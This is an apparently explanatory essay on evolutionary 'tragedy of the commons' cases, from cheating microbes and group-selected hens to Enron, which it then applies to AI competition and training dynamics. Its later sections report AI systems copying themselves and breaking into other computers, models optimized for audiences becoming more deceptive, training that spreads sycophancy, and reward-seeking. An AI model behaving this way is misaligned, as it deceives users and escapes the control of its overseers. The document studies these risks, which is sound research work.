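Eleven days before Yudkowsky's essay appeared, Rankin, Bargum and Kokko (2007) published *The tragedy of the commons in evolutionary biology*, a review of cases where competition among individuals damages something they all need. They distinguish a "collapsing" tragedy, which destroys the shared resource, from a "component" tragedy, which only reduces it. Trees that grow tall to shade their neighbors put material into trunks that they could have put into seeds, yet forests persist. Most of the cases in the review are component tragedies. Rankin and colleagues point out that collapses are hard to study because they often destroy the population biologists would need to observe.

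### Cheating microbes

Such collapses are easier to see in microbes. When cells of the soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* starve, they gather into mounds, where some of them become hardy spores. Some mutants don't produce the signals needed for this, so they make few or no spores by themselves, but they do very well when other cells supply the signals. In *Mutation of rpoB Shifts the Nutrient Threshold Triggering Myxococcus Multicellular Development*, one such cheater made up 1% of the starting cells and about 25% of the viable spores. A cheater cell was about 33 times as likely as a cooperator to leave a spore.

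According to the project's page, *MyxoEE-2*, Francesca Fiegna and Gregory Velicer mixed each of three cheaters with cooperators at a ratio of 1 to 99 in an experiment published in 2003. They put the mixtures through five cycles of growth in rich broth followed by five days of starvation. Some cheaters persisted alongside the cooperators. Others caused crashes that wiped out only the cheaters or, in some cases, the entire population. One cheater mutated into a new cooperator, which the researchers named Phoenix. It displaced the original cooperators and could resist its own cheating ancestor.

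Yeast experiments give clearer numbers on how an adaptation and an outside shock can combine. Yeast cells release an enzyme that breaks down table sugar, and about 99% of the resulting simple sugars drift away to other cells. In *Feedback between Population and Evolutionary Dynamics Determines the Fate of Social Microbial Populations*, Sanchez and Gore (2013) mixed these cooperators with cheaters, cells that lacked the enzyme. Each day they diluted the cultures 667-fold and let them regrow. Cheaters grew to about 91% of the cells, but the population was only about 3% smaller than one of pure cooperators. They then made conditions harsher.

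| Change in the daily dilution | Surviving populations without cheaters | Surviving populations with cheaters |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000-fold for one day | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| From 667-fold to 1,739-fold in one step | 6 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| From 667-fold to 1,739-fold in two steps | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

After a severe dilution, the mixed populations had too few enzyme-producing cells left to feed themselves. Neither the cheating nor the dilution killed them on its own. The two kinds of population would have seemed almost equally healthy to anyone who had only counted their cells before the dilution.

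Cheating may be less dangerous outside the laboratory. *Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms* (January 2025) suggests that *Myxococcus* cheats less in some natural conditions than after growth in rich laboratory food, because a poor diet beforehand can reduce or prevent cheating. *The Limits of Our Explanation* describes laboratory cooperators that evolved to suppress cheaters after long exposure to them. Population collapses caused by cheaters can also help cooperators recover. Moreno-Fenoll, Cavaliere and colleagues (2017), in *Eco-evolutionary feedbacks can rescue cooperation in microbial populations*, found this in spatially divided populations of bacteria they had engineered to need a shared substance to survive a lethal stress.

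### Selection among species

Selection can also act among species, because species that don't destroy themselves outlast those that do. Yudkowsky claims in the text on Read the Sequences that nobody has found a complex adaptation whose only possible explanation is that it preserves a species. The nightshade family, which includes tomatoes and potatoes, is a good test of this claim because many of its species have a complex system that makes a plant reject its own pollen.

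Selection within a species often favors plants that lose the ability to reject their own pollen. A plant that fertilizes its own seeds passes two copies of each gene to every seed, and its pollen can still pass one copy to the seed of another plant. It can therefore pass on three copies for every two passed on by a plant that cannot fertilize itself. Self-fertilization spreads unless inbreeding badly weakens the offspring, yet many nightshades still reject their own pollen.

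Goldberg, Kohn and colleagues (2010), in *Species selection maintains self-incompatibility*, found that lineages with the system produce new species faster, after subtracting extinctions, than lineages without it. A simple calculation shows how this could preserve the trait. If lineages lose the system at rate q and never regain it, and if those that have it multiply faster by d, the share of species with the system settles at

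1 − q/d.

If q = 0.2 and d = 0.4 per million years, half of the species have the trait. If d were smaller than q, it would disappear.

Family trees cannot easily show what caused the difference, because related species share many other traits. Zenil-Ferguson, Burleigh and colleagues (2019), in *Interaction among ploidy, breeding system and lineage diversification*, compared 29 models of the nightshades' history. The best model combined the breeding system with another factor that they had not measured. Researchers have found similar patterns in the primrose and evening-primrose families.

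The nightshades are consistent with Yudkowsky's claim, because rejecting its own pollen also benefits the individual plant by preventing inbred seeds. Selection within species could therefore have built the system, while selection among species explains why it remains common. Yudkowsky's argument about complexity supports this explanation. Each new part of a complex adaptation is useful only if the other parts are already common, so many genes have to spread through the population one after another. Selection among species can favor a lineage in which this has happened, but it acts on far fewer births and deaths than selection among individuals does.

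Extinction can still change which traits exist without improving any individual's chances. DeLong, Coblentz and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence for the Stability Selection Mechanism in a Live Predator–Prey System*, kept single-celled *Paramecium* with a predator, *Didinium*. The stability of each pairing depended on the prey's genes. When unstable pairings died out, the average traits of the remaining prey changed, even though selection among individuals had not favored the change.

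Rankin and colleagues suggest that a similar process might favor genetic arrangements that make cheating difficult. In social amoebae, which form stalks and spores much as *Myxococcus* forms mounds, some mutations that would let a cell avoid becoming stalk also stop it from becoming a spore. Species with such safeguards might outlast others. But a gene can affect both stalks and spores simply because cells need it for both, so the safeguard may be a by-product.

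## From natural selection to other optimization processes

Yudkowsky thinks the lesson of these cases applies beyond biology. In *An Alien God* he treats evolution as an optimization process, his term for anything that steers outcomes into a small set that chance alone would almost never reach. The definition includes an engineer's work but doesn't require a mind. Natural selection acts non-randomly on random mutations, and over millions of years it has produced eyes and wings.

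Yudkowsky argues that natural selection has no foresight, because only differences in copying that have actually occurred can change gene frequencies. He also argues that it does not serve any species, individual or gene.

### No foresight

The human retina is built backward. Its nerves lie in front of the light-sensitive cells and leave a blind spot where they pass through. An engineer could turn the cells around and reroute the nerves at the same time, but no single mutation does both. An animal with only half of the redesign would be blind, so the better retina never evolves. Human taste also shows that natural selection doesn't plan ahead. Calories were reliably scarce for our ancestors, so genes for craving them spread, and nothing prepared us for a time when food would be plentiful.

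Natural selection can favor a trait with a delayed benefit, as long as the benefit goes mainly to descendants who still carry the gene for it. When males are scarce, for example, the advantage of bearing sons appears only among a mother's grandchildren.

Past selection can also produce adaptations that look like foresight. In many desert plants, only some of the seeds sprout after the first rain, so a drought cannot kill all of a plant's offspring. This trait evolved because droughts wiped out families whose seeds all sprouted at once. The biologists Richard Watson and Eörs Szathmáry argued in 2016 that past selection can even shape how bodies develop, so that new mutations are more likely to be useful. But both effects work only when the future resembles the past, because a danger without precedent cannot change gene frequencies until it arrives.

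### Serving nobody

Selection helps individuals only where the help also leads to more copies of the genes responsible. Old elephants starve when their last set of teeth wears out. They no longer breed, so a painless death would not make any gene more or less common. Ichneumon wasps paralyze caterpillars, which their larvae then eat alive. An anesthetic would be a very small burden on the wasps, but a person who wanted to plead for the caterpillars would find, in Yudkowsky's words, "no one to argue with".

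Many biologists would reply that selection at least serves genes. Yet rival alleles compete for shares of a fixed total. If an allele has frequency p<sub>i</sub> and leaves w<sub>i</sub> copies for each one it has now, its frequency in the next generation is

p<sub>i</sub>w<sub>i</sub> / w̄,

where w̄ is the average number of copies that all the alleles leave. The new frequencies always add up to one, so whatever one allele gains, its rivals lose. If every allele doubled its rate of copying, w̄ would double too and no frequency would change.

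Competition between alleles is zero-sum only for their shares of the gene pool, since a growing population can contain more copies of every allele. But even an allele that gains share can disappear, as a driving Y chromosome does when the last males die. Asking how a trait helps the genes that produce it is still useful because the answer predicts which traits will evolve, though those traits don't necessarily leave genes as a whole better off.

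Yudkowsky counts as many "evolutions" as there are reproducing populations, so there is no single process that could serve nature as a whole. For example, selection among foxes favors catching rabbits, while selection among rabbits favors escaping foxes.

### Hens, beetles and traders

Selective breeding can run into the same problems, even though people choose what to select for. Yudkowsky's *Conjuring An Evolution To Serve You* describes how poultry breeders selected the hens that laid the most eggs. Egg production rose, but a hen can also lay more by driving her cage-mates away from food. The breeding produced hens that pecked one another to death unless farmers clipped their beaks or caged them separately.

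William Muir, a geneticist at Purdue University, tried selecting whole groups instead. He caged hens from the same family together and bred from the best cages. Yudkowsky reports that after six generations, average survival had risen from 160 to 348 days and egg mass per bird from 5.3 to 13.3 kg. Dividing egg mass by days survived shows an increase of only about 15%, from about 33 to 38 grams a day, so most of the extra egg mass came from hens living longer.

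He also gives death rates at 58 weeks of age: 20% in the group-selected line, 54% in a control line and 89% in a commercial line with unclipped beaks. Housing families together helped because a hen that spared her cage-mates was sparing relatives. This housing raised relatedness within the group, which is F<sub>ST</sub> in the condition for altruism to spread.

One reader objected that the experiment was designed to produce this effect, and that few farm animals live packed together as hens do. Breeders of cattle and crops usually ignore effects on neighbors, and yields go up every year anyway. Yudkowsky's own figures support this objection, since American milk output per cow doubled between 1905 and 1965 and doubled again after that. Selecting individuals works well when an animal cannot improve its score much by harming its neighbors. A cow can give more milk without reducing her neighbor's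 output, but a hen in a crowded cage can gain by bullying.

Selecting groups does not guarantee the result people have in mind either. The biologist Michael Wade selected populations of flour beetles for low numbers of adults. According to *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism*, the adults evolved to eat eggs and larvae, especially female larvae, rather than to lay fewer eggs, as someone who believed in animals' natural restraint might have expected. This oversimplifies Wade's 1976 report, which attributes the differences between his lines to changes in fertility, development time and body weight as well as cannibalism. In his control populations, which he did not select as groups, selection among individuals cut the average number of adults from over 200 to about 50 in nine rounds.

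Yudkowsky's third example is Enron, the energy-trading company that collapsed in 2001. Its executive Jeff Skilling fired the bottom tenth of employees every year and gave the top performers large raises and bonuses. Yudkowsky quotes a blog that compares the traders to the hens and says the company was selecting for aggression and dishonesty.

A reader replied that bad incentives explain Enron without any evolution. Another defended the comparison, arguing that Enron had a selection criterion and its employees supplied the changes by finding easier ways to score well. The first reader has the better case, because traders can work out what their employer rewards and start cheating right away. A hen knows nothing of the breeding scheme, so her line can change only through which hens have chicks. Dismissals may have made Enron's staff more ruthless, but the example doesn't let us separate that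 effect from what the staff learned.

### Where evolution can occur

Yudkowsky set strict limits on the idea. In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, published the day after *Evolving to Extinction*, he argued that competition alone does not build complex adaptations. For that, things must copy themselves, the copies must vary, and the variations must affect how many further copies they make. The copying must also be faithful enough for small improvements to accumulate over many generations.

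Companies fail the last test because a successful company has no equivalent of DNA, and its imitators reproduce its methods only roughly. If each imitator kept 90% of what made the company it copied unusual, only about 35% would be left after ten rounds of imitation.

Copying can also be too exact for evolution to occur. Engineers could encrypt the instructions of a self-copying machine so that any error turned them into nonsense. The machine would multiply but never evolve, because no altered copy would work.

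The amount of selection matters as well. *Conjuring An Evolution To Serve You* warns that a few generations of breeding involve very little selection compared with 3.85 billion years of evolution. Removing the worst tenth of a population ten times leaves 35%, which is about as selective as keeping the best third once. An evolutionary biologist in the comments thought Yudkowsky overemphasized evolution's slowness. Multicellular life took billions of years to appear, but strong selection can produce simple forms of it quickly in a laboratory, so the long wait may only mean that selection had not favored it.

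### AI systems as a competing population

Two debates about AI draw on evolution. One concerns AI systems as a population in which some kinds spread faster than others. The essay is directly relevant to it because it describes how a trait can spread among competitors and harm all of them.

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argues that competition pushes companies and armed forces to adopt AI systems that give them an advantage and to hand over more decisions to keep up. Systems that are good at gaining influence and avoiding shutdown then become more common, even if nobody wants that. A company that holds back loses ground to one that doesn't, much as a fox that eats fewer rabbits leaves more for its neighbors' cubs.

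The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied in *The Selfish Machine?* that AI undergoes a different kind of selection. Wild animals are selfish because nobody chose which of them would breed. People choose which AI systems to copy, so AI should turn out more like dogs than wolves, unless people give up that control.

In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make a similar distinction. In their "breeder" scenarios, humans control reproduction and decide what counts as success, while in "ecosystem" scenarios, selection arises from an open environment. Boudry agreed with them that uncontrolled evolution would be very dangerous but thought they had overstated how near it is.

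In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer in part that breeding can go wrong too. People judge complicated AI systems by their behavior, and tests of behavior can miss rare disasters. If a system fails catastrophically once in 100,000 uses, a test of 10,000 uses has a 90% chance of finding nothing, and a breeder can't correct a fault that has never appeared. The hens support the claim that breeding can go wrong, since breeders were in full control and still produced birds that killed one another. But those deaths were obvious, and a different breeding scheme greatly reduced them within six generations.

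Müller and colleagues also cite reports that AI systems have copied themselves without explicit instructions and have broken into other computers to do so. They accept that this did not result from evolution. By Yudkowsky's criteria, copying is only the first requirement. Exact copies of a program add no variation, so selection could not act until altered copies arose and passed on their differences. The reports therefore show only that the first requirement has been met. Müller and colleagues give this more weight than Boudry does because they want regulation before the danger is certain.

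Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, point out that regulators cannot use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until it can be measured. They propose an "evolvability risk assessment" that would cover the system around the model as well as the model itself.

Competition can make AI less honest even while people remain in control. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) optimized language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users.

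| What the models competed for | Gain in success | Accompanying change |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Votes | 4.9% | 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Engagement | 7.5% | 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more promotion of harmful behavior |

This happened even when the models had instructions to stay truthful. The study resembles selection in the henhouse more than selection in the wild, because the researchers chose the measure of success and did the training. It shows that competing for an audience can favor deception, but the models did not reproduce, so it cannot show whether deceptive systems would displace honest ones in a real market.

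### Training compared with evolution

The other debate compares natural selection with the training of a single AI system. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares point out that selection for passing on genes produced people who use contraception and eat calorie-free sweeteners. They argue that training an AI system toward a goal may likewise give it drives that match the goal during training but depart from it later.

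This argument relies only on natural selection's lack of foresight. Training, like selection, reinforces what has worked so far and does not prepare for new conditions. The rest of *Evolving to Extinction* has little bearing on the argument, because it describes harmful traits that spread through competition within a population, and a single AI system in training has no such competitors.

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), AI researcher Quintin Pope rejects the comparison between evolution and AI training. He argues that evolution shaped the genome, which only sets up a brain that then learns for itself. Training adjusts an AI system's behavior directly, so he compares it to learning within a person's lifetime. His argument weakens the inference from human evolution to AI, but learning within a lifetime doesn't anticipate new conditions either.

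Jacob Cannell accepts the comparison but draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that evolution succeeded in making a species that spreads its genes, because there are now eight billion humans. But an allele's share can rise whether a species grows or shrinks, so the size of the human population is poor evidence of what selection favored. The same point limits what Yudkowsky and Soares can conclude. If selection has no goal, people who use contraception have not failed to meet one, and the comparison shows only that a process can produce minds whose aims differ from what it reinforced.

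Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI, objected in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on analogies where they need evidence from real AI systems. Researchers have since begun to use mathematics from population genetics to measure how traits spread in training.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, studied reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely. They treat every possible pairing of a prompt and an answer as a member of a population, with its probability as its frequency. If s is the amount of some trait in an answer and ω is the factor by which a training step multiplies the answer's probability, the average level of the trait changes by

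ΔT = Cov(ω, s).

This is the main term of an equation that George Price published in 1970 to describe natural selection. The second term accounts for changes in the trait score of a given answer, and it is zero when the trait depends only on the text. Suppose half of a model's answers agree with the user, and a training step makes those answers 10% more likely and the others 10% less likely. The covariance is 0.05, so the share of answers that agree rises from 50% to 55%.

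The researchers tested this by training a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a suggested answer from the user, and the model was rewarded only for being correct. When the suggestions were right at least half the time in training, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in later tests. It did not do so when they were right 10% or 25% of the time. A random guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so copying the user earns more reward than guessing only if the user is right more often than that. The equation's estimate of the final change was within 0.033 of the measured value.

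A trait can spread during training without being rewarded itself, because it often accompanies something that is rewarded. Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking. Their equation accounts for each change using the probabilities both before and after a training step, so it does not predict where training will lead.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) predicts that each batch of training adds to a behavior's weight in proportion to π × Ā, where π is the share of the model's answers that show the behavior and Ā is those answers' average advantage over other answers. After fitting one constant on a single training run, the researchers compared the predicted gains with those in 318 runs and found a correlation of 0.79.

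The formula shows the lack of foresight. A behavior in 20% of answers with an advantage of 0.5 gains weight five times as fast as one in 1% of answers with an advantage of 2, although the rare behavior is four times as good. A behavior that never appears gains no weight, however useful it would be. Rarity slows growth more here than in natural selection, where the odds of a driving Y double each generation even when almost no males carry it.

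The possible answers to a prompt also compete in a sense, because their probabilities add up to one. An answer can become more likely only if others become less likely, so the competition is zero-sum, as it is among alleles. But the total probability can't shrink the way a population can, so training has no counterpart to evolving to extinction.

Many safety researchers worry about reward-seeking, a trait in which a model works out what will earn a reward and does that. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favors strategies that work across many tasks, including reward-seeking. Training reinforces a trick for one kind of puzzle only when that puzzle comes up, whereas working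 out what the grader wants can earn reward on any task. In the simple mathematical model of *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate if training is varied enough.

Developers can respond as the poultry breeders did, by changing what they select for. Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer shows an unwanted trait. This works only if developers already know which trait to look for and can measure it. If the measure misses some forms of the trait, those forms could still spread.
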